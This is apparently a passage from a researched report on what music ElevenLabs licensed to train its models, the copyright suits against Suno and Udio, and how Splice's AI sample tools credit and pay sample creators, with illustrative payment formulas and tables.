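Other recent comparisons leave out ElevenLabs. *TTM-Bench* (2026) measured 13 systems against 100 reference tracks, but the only commercial ones were versions of Google's Lyria and Stable Audio. In *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 people with music-making experience compared Alibaba's model with those of Suno, Mureka and MiniMax. There seems to be no published test in which producers put ElevenLabs' loops or single instruments into their own tracks and compared them with recorded samples.

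## What music were ElevenLabs' models trained on, and under what licences?

ElevenLabs has not published a list of the recordings it used to train its music models, so the best evidence is a series of licensing announcements. When the company launched its first music model on 5 August 2025, it also announced its best-known licensing deals, with Merlin and Kobalt, two large organisations in independent music. ElevenLabs wrote in the press release that these deals were for a later model, Eleven Music Pro, due "in the coming months". It credited the first model to "a range of partners" without naming them.

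ElevenLabs does not appear to have released anything called Eleven Music Pro. Music v2, which came out nine months later, may be the same project under another name. The difference matters for Splice because it may have started building its tools on v1.

### Kobalt and Merlin

Kobalt is a publisher that manages compositions for songwriters. Merlin negotiates licences for independent labels and distributors, which mostly control recordings. A developer that trains on a finished song copies both the composition and the recording, so ElevenLabs wanted permission for both. Billboard reported in August 2025 that a work was eligible only if Kobalt and Merlin's members controlled all the rights in it. A song with three writers would presumably be ineligible if one had signed with another publisher.

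That rule probably excludes a lot of well-known music. Dataconomy's *ElevenLabs launches AI music tool with commercial rights* (2025) listed Adele, Nirvana and Beck among the artists the two organisations represent, but this doesn't show that ElevenLabs trained on their music. A Kobalt representative also told TechCrunch that artists had to opt in. Merlin's deals are opt-in too, but its members are companies, so a label may be able to opt in without asking each of its artists.

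Kobalt explained the payments to its songwriters in an email that Billboard obtained. Participants share a royalty pool in proportion to the number of their works in the training data. A source close to the deal said that popular works count for more, based on their performance on other digital platforms. Roughly, songwriter i receives

paymentᵢ = P × wᵢnᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼnⱼ

Here P is the pool, n is the number of a songwriter's works in the training data, w is the average popularity weight of those works, and the sum covers all participants. Suppose the pool held $1 million and ElevenLabs trained on 50,000 works. A songwriter with ten works of average popularity would get $200. These numbers are made up because neither the size of the pool nor the weights are public. She would get the same amount whether thousands of generated tracks resembled her songs or none did. Paying her by resemblance would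 require attribution, an estimate of which training recordings influenced a given output.

Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years, so it would end around August 2027 if it began when ElevenLabs announced it. It is unclear what would then happen to a model ElevenLabs had already trained, since deleting a song from a dataset doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Kobalt also secured a "most favoured nations" clause, which entitles it to terms as good as those of any other publisher or label. This was a gain for Kobalt because publishers have often earned less than labels. According to Billboard's sources, Merlin's deal has a similar payment structure and safeguards.

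Those safeguards mostly concern the model's output. Kobalt promised its songwriters "no identifiable soundalikes", no song titles or artist names in the output, and watermarking to monitor use. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026) bans users from entering the names of artists, songs, albums, labels or publishers, or a distinctive portion of a song's lyrics. This ban limits what users can request, but doesn't show what the model was trained on. In the same terms, ElevenLabs declines to guarantee that any output carries a watermark, though it may still watermark everything.

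The model's purpose has also changed since songwriters first heard about it. Kobalt's email described a production music library, with uses like "background music for brands, agencies and studios". In April 2026 ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic for ordinary fans, which Billboard called an apparent shift in the business plan. Billboard could not establish whether the payment structure would also change. Splice's tools would add another use, making parts for commercially released records. A songwriter who was happy to help generate background music for adverts might be less willing to help generate guitar parts for other songwriters. The licence may well permit that use, but its full terms are not public.

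### SourceAudio

SourceAudio runs a platform where film, television and advertising producers license music. Its agreement with ElevenLabs is the most explicit about training. SourceAudio (2025) announced on 22 July 2025 that ElevenLabs would get access to "millions of pre-cleared songs" to train its models. Rightsholders had opted 14 million of the platform's 33 million songs into its AI licensing programme.

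ElevenLabs may have received far fewer than 14 million tracks. SourceAudio's chief executive said that the company had activated "many" of its catalogues for the deal, and Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* said it was unclear whether every track was usable. SourceAudio's conditions for the programme include "no direct song replication or substitution with synthetic data". The ban on substitution presumably stops developers from using the licensed songs to generate artificial training data that would replace them.

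SourceAudio pays rightsholders either up front or over the term of each licence, but it has not published figures for ElevenLabs. The rightsholder is not always the composer, because production libraries often buy a composer's rights outright. Such a library could opt in its whole catalogue and keep the fee.

SourceAudio is the most likely known source for the first model, because its deal came before the launch and ElevenLabs did not reserve it for a later version. On launch day, Staniszewski mentioned SourceAudio, Merlin, Kobalt and "a number of other partners" whom the press release left out. One of these may be LANDR, a music production and distribution platform that had an earlier deal with ElevenLabs, according to Billboard. LANDR runs an opt-in programme that licenses music for AI training and announced its first payouts in 2026, but Sound On Sound's report on the programme does not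 name the AI companies involved.

### Believe

Believe is a French music company that distributes independent artists' recordings and owns TuneCore, a similar service for artists who release their own music. Believe confirmed a licence with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. The article gives no details of the rights or payments, or of whether artists opt in. But Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said that AI platforms must "compensate artists fairly for training", so the licence probably covers training.

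ElevenLabs launched Music v2 a few weeks later. In the launch post, the company mentioned Believe as an example of "growing alignment across the music industry" but did not say that Believe's recordings were in the training data. A few weeks would be a short time to add a large catalogue to a nearly finished model, unless Believe had delivered the music before confirming the deal.

Believe may not need to ask each artist before licensing their music for AI training. *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* (Wieduwilt, 2026) summarises a Billboard investigation which found that Believe's October 2025 distribution agreement lets it license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models". Believe could still give artists and labels a choice, as it did in a later deal with Suno that covers only "participating" artists and labels.

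The later licence from Universal is for the separate remix platform, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal*.

### Licensed, agreed and paid

"Trained on licensed data", "every artist agreed" and "every artist got paid" are three separate claims, though people often treat the first as if it meant the other two. The four agreements support them to different degrees.

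| Partner | Is the licence for training? | Who opts in? | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalt | Yes | Songwriters and artists | A share of a pool, by number and popularity of works |
| Merlin | Yes | Labels and distributors, possibly after asking artists | Reportedly similar to Kobalt |
| SourceAudio | Yes | Rightsholders, including production libraries | Up front or over the licence term |
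| Believe | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |

ElevenLabs claims that its data is licensed, but the wording varies. In August 2025, Staniszewski said the company was "strictly using data we have access to", according to Data Phoenix's *ElevenLabs launches an AI music generator that creates full songs*. That is a weak assurance, since plenty of unlicensed music is accessible online. By April 2026, Derek Cournoyer, who leads music strategy at ElevenLabs, was referring to "our fully licensed music model", according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. This claim is much stronger, and if it is true, the training data should contain no unlicensed music.

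The AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter, wrote that ElevenLabs had trained v2 "only on licensed data". In its launch post, ElevenLabs wrote that it had built v2 "in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers", which would be true even if some of the data came from elsewhere. The claim that all the data was licensed is plausible, given how many deals ElevenLabs has signed, but it rests on the company's word.

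The public record does not show that every artist agreed. The evidence of consent is strongest for Kobalt's songwriters. For other artists, a company may have consented on their behalf, sometimes under contracts they signed before ElevenLabs had a music model. Jason Boyarski, a music lawyer quoted in Wieduwilt's summary, said that some labels think they "technically don't need special approvals to train".

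There is even less evidence about payment, and ElevenLabs has not published how much it has paid for music. It says it has paid creators more than $11 million, but that money went to people who supplied voices for its speech products. Money paid to a label may not reach the musicians either. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over money from their settlements with AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

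### Has anyone audited the data?

No outside body appears to have published an audit of ElevenLabs' music training data. The industry's closest equivalent to an audit is a certificate from Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies AI models whose developers used no copyrighted work without a licence. A developer that relies on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, cannot qualify.

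ElevenLabs is missing from an undated Fairly Trained list of certified models. The list seems to date from 2024, before ElevenLabs had a music generator, so it doesn't show whether the company is certified now. Companies apply for certification by answering written questions, as the organisation's founder explained in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. Those answers are useful evidence, but weaker than an inspector's comparison of the training files with the contracts.

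### Why licensing became a selling point

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, the two best-known AI song generators, for training on their recordings without permission. ElevenLabs entered the market 14 months later with licences already in place, a contrast that Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* drew immediately. Splice had an obvious reason to care about this difference because its business depends on paying sample creators.

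In a court filing of 20 October 2026, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with a downloading program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Its main defence is fair use, which US courts decide by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

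When the publisher Round Hill sued Suno in August 2026, it named ElevenLabs among the companies whose deals, it said, show a working market for training licences, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. If developers can buy licences, Round Hill can argue that Suno's copying deprived it of a licence fee. Judges have disagreed about whether such a loss should count against fair use.

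The potential damages are large enough to worry anyone who builds a product on a disputed model. In September 2026 Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno over 60,202 more recordings. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, or about $9 billion in total. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June. A court would be very unlikely to award the full amount, but a much smaller award could still put Suno out of business.

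Suno has asked the court to pause that second suit until it decides the fair use question in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Tech Times had expected a fair use ruling in the summer of 2026, but the court had not ruled when Suno made its request on 30 October. In November, the owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued Suno, according to Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

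Udio has settled with two of the three major labels, Universal and Warner. Universal settled first, in October 2025, and granted a licence for a new service that would use models trained on its artists' music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Sony is still suing. In April 2026 a judge let it pursue a claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's copy protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). That claim could survive even if the court finds that the training was fair use.

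In July 2026 Sony sued Udio a second time, after the court refused to let it expand the first case, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again* puts the number of tracks at 30,000. The first case is still in the evidence-gathering stage. On 1 December a judge ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). Sony could use the logs to check how often people asked for music like its artists' and what they got.

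ElevenLabs' advantage has shrunk since 2025, because its rivals now have licences too. Udio has deals with Merlin, Kobalt and Believe, the same partners ElevenLabs advertises. Suno settled with Warner in late 2025 and trained its v6 models on licensed Warner music and data from its own users, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. In April, Believe was blocking the distribution of songs made with Suno, which it called a "pirate studio". By September, Believe had licensed music to Suno and agreed to distribute songs from the new models.

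Universal and Sony argue that Suno's v6 still depends indirectly on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. If the user data includes songs that people generated with Suno's older models, v6 could learn from the recordings those models copied. A developer can therefore hold licences and still face a dispute over whether its model is licensed. ElevenLabs makes a simpler claim, that its music model used cleared content from the start, but outsiders can't check that either.

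### GEMA v. Suno

The most important judgment so far came from Germany. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025 over six well-known songs. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, GEMA entered each song's lyrics and title and a musical style into Suno's generator, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The resulting songs closely resembled the originals. GEMA argued that the model must have memorised the originals, because the prompts could not have supplied the tunes.

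Suno replied that its model contains only mathematical patterns and that the prompts were mainly responsible for the results. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA. The court found that Suno infringed copyright by storing the songs in the model and again by delivering them to users. It ordered Suno to stop using the works without consent, disclose information and pay damages.

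The court also applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation*. It also held that the text and data mining exception in German and EU law did not help Suno. American judges don't have to follow a German court's reading of American law, and the US government has taken the view that developers may train on copyrighted work without infringing. Copyright experts also dispute that a model "contains" a song when it can only reconstruct one from patterns. CMS noted that the judgment was not yet final.

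If higher courts uphold the ruling, it would make licensed training data more valuable in Europe. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that has memorised an unlicensed song is itself an infringing copy, so filtering prompts and outputs would not fully resolve the infringement. Because Splice sells to producers in many countries, it would have good reason to avoid such a model even if American courts accepted Suno's defence.

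### Claims against ElevenLabs

Searches turned up no lawsuit against ElevenLabs over its music models, but the company has faced claims over voices. In 2024 two voice actors alleged that it had trained two default voices, "Bella" and "Adam", on their audiobook recordings without consent. The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2025, according to Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), a filing in a newer case. That case is one of several proposed class actions that journalists and voice actors filed in Illinois in May 2026 against ElevenLabs, Google, Microsoft and others, according to Lidgett's *Google, Meta Hit With Suits Over Use Of Voices For AI* (2026).

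The voice cases concern different models and data, and nobody has proved the allegations in court, but they are still a reason not to assume that ElevenLabs has always licensed its training data. The lack of a music lawsuit is mildly reassuring, because music companies have been quick to sue other AI developers. But rightsholders can't see the training data, and a model that rarely imitates famous songs would give them little reason to suspect that their music was used.

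## How do Splice's existing AI tools work, and how do they pay sample creators?

With Splice's own AI tools, a producer picks one sample to start from, and Splice pays the person who made it. Splice has a record of which sample the producer chose, so it doesn't have to estimate whose recordings influenced the new sound. Kobalt's songwriters, by contrast, receive money from ElevenLabs because their works are in its training data.

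That describes Variations, the main tool Splice announced on 15 April 2026. It is less clear whether Craft pays creators the same way, and Magic Fit does not seem to be out yet.

### Soundcheck

The tools grew out of Soundcheck, a programme in which Splice's customers try unfinished features. Splice's *From inspiration to expression* (2025), a letter from Srivastava dated 3 September, introduced four generative experiments. Variations made new versions of a single sound, and Play turned a sound into an instrument. Transform swapped and combined loops' structure and timbre (the tone colour that makes a guitar sound different from a piano). Blend mixed the textures of several sounds. More than 50 producers and sample creators had tested the experiments over the previous 12 months.

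In 2024 Srivastava said that Splice was working on generative AI but would not use it to generate a library of samples, according to MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators*. Splice has mostly kept to this. Variations generates samples, but it saves them in a tab of the user's library, and Splice says that all the samples in its catalogue are still human-made. This matters to sample creators because large numbers of generated loops in the catalogue would push theirs down the search results.

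### Variations

Variations runs inside the Splice Sounds plugin, which Splice released as a public beta on 3 April 2026. The guitar loop is in C minor at 100 beats per minute, but the producer needs it in A minor at 90 for her hip hop beat. The plugin can transpose and stretch the original recording, as a DAW can, or she can use Variations to get new loops based on that recording, already in the key and tempo she needs.

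She first spends a credit to license the guitar loop, unless she has licensed it before. The plugin then makes five variations, which by default match the key and tempo of her project. She can listen to all five and spend another credit on each one she wants to use. In an example in Splice's guide to the feature, the five variations are horn loops in D sharp minor at 120 beats per minute. Each lasts 16 seconds, or eight bars, which is long enough for a whole section of a beat.

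At launch she could also turn a Complexity knob, which Splice told users to adjust "to taste". The current guide doesn't mention that knob and describes more specific controls:

- **Scale** sets which scale the variations use. On the automatic setting, the tool works this out from the source sample.
- **Pitch weights** favour particular notes. The producer could raise A, C and E to suit an A minor chord.
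- **Adherence** sets how closely the result follows those weights.

These controls do more than transpose a sample, which would move every note by the same amount. Splice says users can make any sample match their chord progression, which usually means changing some notes but not others.

Splice has not published the model's design. Its research lab says it is trying to decode the "timbre, structure, and style" of each sound, so the model may keep the timbre of the source and generate a new musical phrase with it. Splice also says the results have "no artifacts", meaning none of the audible flaws that heavy stretching can cause, but there doesn't seem to be an independent listening test of this claim.

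Splice's documentation is also unclear about whether producers can make variations of their own recordings. According to Splice's release notes for version 0.9.0 of the plugin, users can drag in an audio file or record from their DAW, then create variations of that sound. But in its guide, Splice defines a variation as a sample derived from an existing Splice sample, and elsewhere the company says it uses uploaded loops only to find compatible sounds. The release notes may be badly worded. If they are accurate, some variations are not derived from any Splice creator's sample, and it is unclear who would receive the credit.

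### Craft

Craft is part of Splice INSTRUMENT, the company's virtual instrument. According to Splice's guide, when a user picks a loop she has already licensed and clicks a button, Craft turns the loop into a preset she can play from a keyboard. The preset contains the original sample and 12 altered versions. She switches between them with keyswitches, low keys that select a sound without playing a note.

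Splice also calls these 12 versions "variations", but they have little to do with the other tool. They differ mainly in tone, and all come with the preset. Splice says they can sound drastically different from one another, so it suggests trying several.

Craft requires a Creator or Creator+ plan, so subscribers on the cheaper Sounds plan can't use it. Splice's pages conflict on which sounds Craft accepts. *Make it till you make it*, a Splice marketing page, says Craft can turn "any sound" into an instrument and mentions one-shots as an example, but the guide says that only samples "that are not one shots" appear in the list. The guide is probably the better source, because it describes what users see on screen.

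Splice also says in the guide that Craft uses "our internal AI models" to analyse the frequencies in a sample. This is fairly direct evidence that Splice did not need ElevenLabs for Craft, at least when it wrote the guide.

### Has Magic Fit come out?

Magic Fit, which Splice planned to release in summer 2026, would adapt a sound to the harmony and rhythm of a producer's session. If a track moved from A minor to F major halfway through a guitar loop, for instance, Magic Fit might change the loop to follow. This example is a guess, because MusicRadar noted at the announcement that Splice had given no further details.

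Magic Fit almost certainly missed its release date. On 23 November 2026, Splice was still saying in its guide to Variations that "the Blend and Fit features are coming soon", and "Fit" is presumably Magic Fit. In September, Splice listed Variations and Craft for 2026 in its product timeline, but not Magic Fit. Either page could have been out of date, but together they are reasonably good evidence.

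The sound search in Splice Create, which Synthtopia described, finds samples that already fit a project but doesn't alter others to fit, so it isn't a substitute for a tool that does. Variations comes closer because it generates new audio to match the project's key and tempo.

### From credits to payments

According to Splice's guide, a credit that a producer spends on a variation is "counted as payment to the creator of the original sample".

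| What the producer does | Credits she spends | Uses credited to the guitarist |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses the original loop | 1 | 1 |
| Generates five variations and listens to them | 0 | 0 |
| Licenses two of the variations | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** |

Without Variations, the guitarist might have received one credited use, or none if the loop in C minor was too hard to fit. A variation also costs the producer as much as a human-made sample, so she has no financial reason to prefer generated sounds. A cheaper or unlimited generator would have been worse for sample creators.

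Splice seems to pay for a source sample only once per user, which is a little less generous than its announcement suggested. According to Music Business Worldwide, Splice said it would pay the creator "each time their sound is used as a source". A licence for a Splice sample is permanent, so a producer who licensed the guitar loop in 2019 can apparently generate as many batches of variations from it as she likes today without paying for the source again. The guitarist then earns something new only if the producer keeps a variation.

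Splice does not publish how much it pays creators for a credited use. Sanchez, in *Sample Pack Sales*, checked four sample marketplaces in August 2026 and found that Splice, Loopmasters and ADSR Sounds did not publish a payout percentage. The fourth, Producer Loops, pays creators 50 per cent of the sale price after deductions for VAT and affiliate payouts.

The price of a credit varies, so Splice has no single price to split in half. On the two main monthly plans, a credit costs the subscriber about 10 or 13 cents. Splice also offers new customers the first month of the Creator plan for $4.99, which lowers the price to about 2.5 cents per credit. Under Splice's terms, users can also redeem promotional codes as credits, and subscribers on the single-DAW plans download sounds without any monthly credits. Splice could pay the guitarist the same amount in all these cases or a different amount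 in each.

Unused credits also make it harder to estimate what creators earn per download. Splice's reported revenue of more than $100 million, divided by its nearly 350 million downloads in 2024, comes to roughly 29 cents per download if the two figures cover about the same period. That is more than twice the price of a credit on either main plan. Some of the difference comes from plugins and other products, and some probably comes from subscribers who pay for credits they never use. A creator promised "half" might get 5 cents or 14 cents per download, depending on whether that means half the price of a credit or half of Splice's revenue per download.

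Splice's published totals are old. *You've paid $25 million to musicians* counts payments since 2015 and seems to date from around 2019, so the true total must be far higher by now. Even a newer total would not show how much a typical creator earns, because a few popular creators could account for most of the money. An even earlier Splice post, *We're celebrating $10 million paid to artists*, describes Krs., a producer in Jamaica whose first pack earned four times his annual income within three months, but Splice naturally chose a success story.

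### Does Craft pay the creator again?

Users must license a loop before putting it into Craft, so its creator already has one credited use. Splice's guide doesn't mention a further credit for making the instrument or a further payment to the creator.

Splice's general promises suggest that sample creators should be paid when someone uses Craft. The company tells subscribers, "We won't generate from anyone's work without paying them again." In the September 2025 letter, Srivastava wrote that each use of the Soundcheck tools "triggers a licensing event" that compensates the original creators. Those tools included Play, Craft's apparent forerunner.

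Splice could be keeping this promise without charging the user a credit, for example by sharing part of its Creator plan revenue among people whose loops were used in Craft. It could also argue that Craft transforms a sample rather than "generating" from it, in which case the promise might not apply. The available evidence supports only the first payment, for the original loop.

If Splice releases Blend, which combines different sounds, it will also have to decide how to pay when a single result has two or more original creators. It could give each creator a full credit, which would presumably cost users more, or split one credit among them. Splice hasn't announced which it would do.

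### Could more downloads mean less money per download?

The music journalist Wieduwilt (2026), in *Splice launches 3 GenAI tools (Variations, Craft, Magic Fit)*, raised the possibility that creators' pay could be diluted. If Splice shares out a fixed pool of money and Variations increases the number of downloads, each download would earn less. Under that arrangement, creator i would receive

paymentᵢ = P × dᵢ / D

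where P is the pool, dᵢ is the number of credited downloads of that creator's sounds, and D is the number of credited downloads on the whole service. The alternative is a fixed rate per download, under which other people's downloads make no difference.

The made-up example below compares the two for one guitarist. The pool is $500,000, and the fixed rate is 5 cents.

| | Her downloads | All downloads | Paid from a fixed pool | Paid at a fixed rate |
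|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Variations | 10,000 | 10 million | $500 | $500 |
| Variations add 2 million downloads, none from her loops | 10,000 | 12 million | $417 | $500 |
| Variations add 2 million downloads, 2,000 from her loops | 12,000 | 12 million | $500 | $600 |

With a fixed pool, her downloads would have to grow by 20 per cent for her income to stay the same. Wieduwilt had no evidence that Splice uses a fixed pool. The company says each credit spent on a variation "contributes toward" the creator's payment, which would be true under either arrangement. A pool that grew with subscription revenue would fall in between, because Variations could attract new subscribers as well as lead existing ones to download more.

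Even at a fixed rate, some creators could earn less. Most subscribers have a limited number of credits, so they may spend one on a variation instead of another sample. A producer who once licensed guitar loops from three guitarists might now license one loop and two variations of it, so that one guitarist gets all three credited uses.

This could favour creators who are already popular. Some producers avoid well-known loops because other songs already use them. Splice advertises Variations as a way to "move beyond popular, recognizable sounds", and a producer can do that by generating her own version of a popular loop. Variations could also help obscure creators, whose loops may be good but in an unusual key or tempo. Splice could show which effect is stronger by publishing how variation credits are distributed across its catalogue.

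Splice does not appear to have answered the dilution concern publicly. Its closest reply is in the plugin's FAQ, where it says it designed Variations to extend the value of human-made samples, not to replace them. That entry doesn't address the rate per download.

### Training and consent

Splice promised in its *Responsible AI Principles* (May 2025) to train only on sounds it has the rights to use. It also promised that when those sounds "contribute to AI-powered features, the people behind them get paid".

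Splice says it trained the Variations model on "licensed, royalty-free content" and not on users' projects or personal data. It doesn't specify whether that content was its own catalogue, recordings it licensed from elsewhere, or both. "Royalty-free" doesn't imply permission to train an AI model, and Splice's own royalty-free licence forbids subscribers from doing so. The right to train must come from Splice's contracts with the people who supplied the recordings.

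Payment for training is separate from payment for variations. If a drummer's loops helped train the model but no producer ever picks one as the source for a variation, she would earn nothing under the payment process Splice describes. Under a broad reading of the principles, she should receive something, since her loops contributed to an AI feature. Splice may pay creators for training under private agreements, but its public pages don't describe any such payment.

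A slogan on Splice's plans page, "We will never train AI on your work," adds to the confusion. The page is aimed at potential subscribers, so "your work" probably means the music they make with Splice. Sample creators could easily think the promise covers their work too, but they would be wrong if Splice trained Variations on its own catalogue.

Wieduwilt was also concerned about consent. He found nothing in the launch material about whether sample creators had a choice about letting producers generate variations from their sounds, and Splice had announced no way to opt out. He thought the terms creators had already accepted probably allowed it. If so, many may have given permission before the tools existed.

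The public documents don't settle this, because Splice's *Terms of Use* cover people who download sounds, and its contracts with the people who supply them are not public. A Splice post about copyright and originality mentions two of the conditions for suppliers: they may not make samples out of existing songs or other samples, and they must promise that supplying a sound doesn't violate any other agreement, such as the licence for a virtual instrument. Neither condition limits what Splice may do with the sounds.

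Splice also says that Variations works with any of the 3 million or more samples in its catalogue. If that is literally true, nobody has successfully opted out, and the tool probably doesn't depend on individual opt-ins, since it is unlikely that every creator and label agreed. Splice could have asked suppliers to accept new contract terms before the launch, but it hasn't mentioned doing so.

Splice at least partly kept its promise to talk to creators before releasing tools. By September 2025, about seven months before the launch, it had tested the tools with more than 50 producers and sample creators. Such testing can improve a tool and reveal objections, but the testers can't consent on behalf of the other creators in the catalogue.

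Splice did less well on transparency. The principles include the promise "No buried footnotes. No vague reassurances." Splice is clear about when a user spends a credit and who benefits, but much vaguer about how much the creator receives, where the training data comes from and whether a creator can refuse.

### What sample creators think

The sample creators who have commented publicly are positive. Ms Mavy, who founded the sample label Afroplug, said paying creators for each download was "exactly what the industry needs as AI tools scale". She expected the tools to give her label more opportunities for its sounds and more ways to earn. Oliver, another sample creator, said that artists often feel like an afterthought when companies rush out AI tools, but that Splice had built its tools with creators.

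Splice chose both of these people. Oliver's quotation comes from Splice's press release, which the website Rekkerd reprinted, and Ms Mavy's comments appeared in coverage of the same launch. KSHMR, who made one of Splice's first artist sample packs and tested the Soundcheck tools, said they would each be "groundbreaking plugins on their own", but did not comment on the payments. A company is unlikely to quote an unhappy supplier in its press release, though nothing suggests that any of the three was insincere.

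Criticism from sample creators is harder to find. Wieduwilt, a journalist, advised creators to write down their current rate per download before variations became common, so that they could check later whether it had fallen. Two Splice customers raised concerns on a forum for music software users. In *SPLICE latest to go AI*, bermudagold (2026) complained that paying a credit for every variation, the charge that funds the sample creator's payment, could make it difficult to keep track of spending. Another user in the thread said they would probably cancel if Splice didn't disclose which samples were AI-made.

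The lack of public complaints from creators is only weak evidence that they are satisfied. Variations had been out for about eight months by early December 2026, so some creators may have received few payments for variations. Those who depend on Splice for income also have a reason to keep objections private. An independent survey would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

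## Would tools built on ElevenLabs' models pay artists fairly?

The answer depends mostly on whether a tool starts from a sample that somebody made. Splice and ElevenLabs promised "fair compensation for artists" without describing a product, so the best available test is to consider three hypothetical tools they might plausibly build. Neither company has announced who would earn money from such tools, so the claims below about payment are inferences from how the two companies work today.

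### Three possible tools

With a variation tool, a producer picks a guitar loop from Splice's catalogue and asks for a new version of it, as she already can with Variations. ElevenLabs' models could generate that version, since they accept reference audio, and Splice could credit the guitarist as it does now. The owners of the music ElevenLabs trained on could also be paid, if their licences entitle them to a share of revenue.

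A credit costs a subscriber 10 or 13 cents on the main plans. The guitarist, Splice and ElevenLabs would have to share that, so each might get little. Unless ElevenLabs charged very little, Splice would have to accept a lower margin or pay the guitarist less.

This method also pays the guitarist because the producer chose her loop, even if it barely affected the result. At the weakest of ElevenLabs' reference settings, her loop might have almost no influence on the new one. This flaw seems acceptable because the rule is simple and an auditor could check it against Splice's records.

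A producer using a text tool types "warm fingerpicked guitar, A minor, 90 BPM" and gets a loop. She hasn't chosen anyone's sample, so Splice can't credit an artist or pay one per download. Only the owners of the training music would have a claim to payment. If ElevenLabs had paid them a flat fee in advance, the new loop would earn artists nothing.

If ElevenLabs never trained on Splice's catalogue, even payments based on a perfect estimate of influence would give Splice's creators little or nothing. A few of their sounds may be in the training data, inside finished songs whose producers used Splice. But the samples are royalty-free, so their creators presumably have no claim on the training fees those songs earn.

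A text tool would also break Splice's promise to start every tool with human-made sounds, unless it first used the text to search the catalogue and then sent the best match to the model as a reference. In that case, a sample creator would still get paid.

A producer with drums and a guitar loop in her project might ask a fitting tool for a bass part to go with them. If she picks a bass sample for the tool to adapt, Splice can pay its creator as usual. If the tool writes the bass part from the project alone, she hasn't chosen a source sample, but the guitar loop that set the harmony may be a Splice sample.

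Researchers at Neutune, a company in Seoul, have built a generator called MixAudio that keeps track of such inputs. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which generates separate parts from audio, without any text. For each new part, it takes a short reference recording and, optionally, a mix of the existing parts, and it logs both.

To test whether the reference and the mix each affected the part, Kim and colleagues swapped one and kept the other fixed. Swapping the reference raised the part's similarity in timbre to the new reference from 0.63 to 0.89. Swapping the mix raised the correlation between the part's harmony and the new mix from 0.00 to 0.21 and hardly changed the timbre. They therefore credit the reference to the owner of a recording and the mix to the owner of a composition, a division based on the model's behaviour and not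 on copyright law.

Splice could use similar records to pay the guitarist a little when her loop shapes a new bass part, but the records wouldn't show how to pay the owners of the training music.

| Hypothetical tool | Who could earn from Splice's catalogue? | Could owners of the training music earn from each use? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation tool | The creator of the chosen sample | Yes, if their licences share revenue |
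| Text tool | Nobody, unless Splice adds a source sample or a separate fund | Yes, if their licences share revenue |
| Fitting tool | The creator of a chosen sample, or perhaps creators whose samples are in the project | Yes, if their licences share revenue |

### Dividing the money for training

The simplest way to pay a musician for training a model on her work is a flat fee. She gets the money even if the product fails, but she gets no more if it succeeds.

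A share of revenue grows with the product, but it still has to be divided among artists. One easy method is to count recordings. Another is to divide the money by usage, as Spotify does when it bases payouts on each rightsholder's share of streams. But a model doesn't play its training recordings when it generates a loop, so a developer would have to get popularity figures from elsewhere. ElevenLabs' reported arrangement with Kobalt's songwriters combines the number of works with their popularity. The last option, attribution, would divide the money by each recording's estimated influence on what the model generates.

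Suppose a year's payments to three owners of training music come to $10,000. All the numbers below are made up.

| | Production library | Independent label | Solo guitarist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the training data | 8,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Share of streams elsewhere | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Estimated influence on the output | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| **Paid by flat fees agreed in advance** | $6,000 | $3,500 | $500 |
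| **Paid by number of recordings** | $8,000 | $1,900 | $100 |
| **Paid by streams** | $1,000 | $8,800 | $200 |
| **Paid by attribution** | $4,500 | $3,500 | $2,000 |

The guitarist gets from $100 to $2,000, depending on the method. Counting recordings favours the library and would reward anyone who padded a catalogue with near-duplicates. The label does better if streams are counted, but its hits may be popular because of their singers, who have no bearing on a guitar loop. If revenue doubled, the guitarist's payment would double under every method except the flat fee.

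Attribution looks like the fairest method for a tool that makes samples, provided that the guitarist's 20 per cent is accurate.

### Can anyone measure influence?

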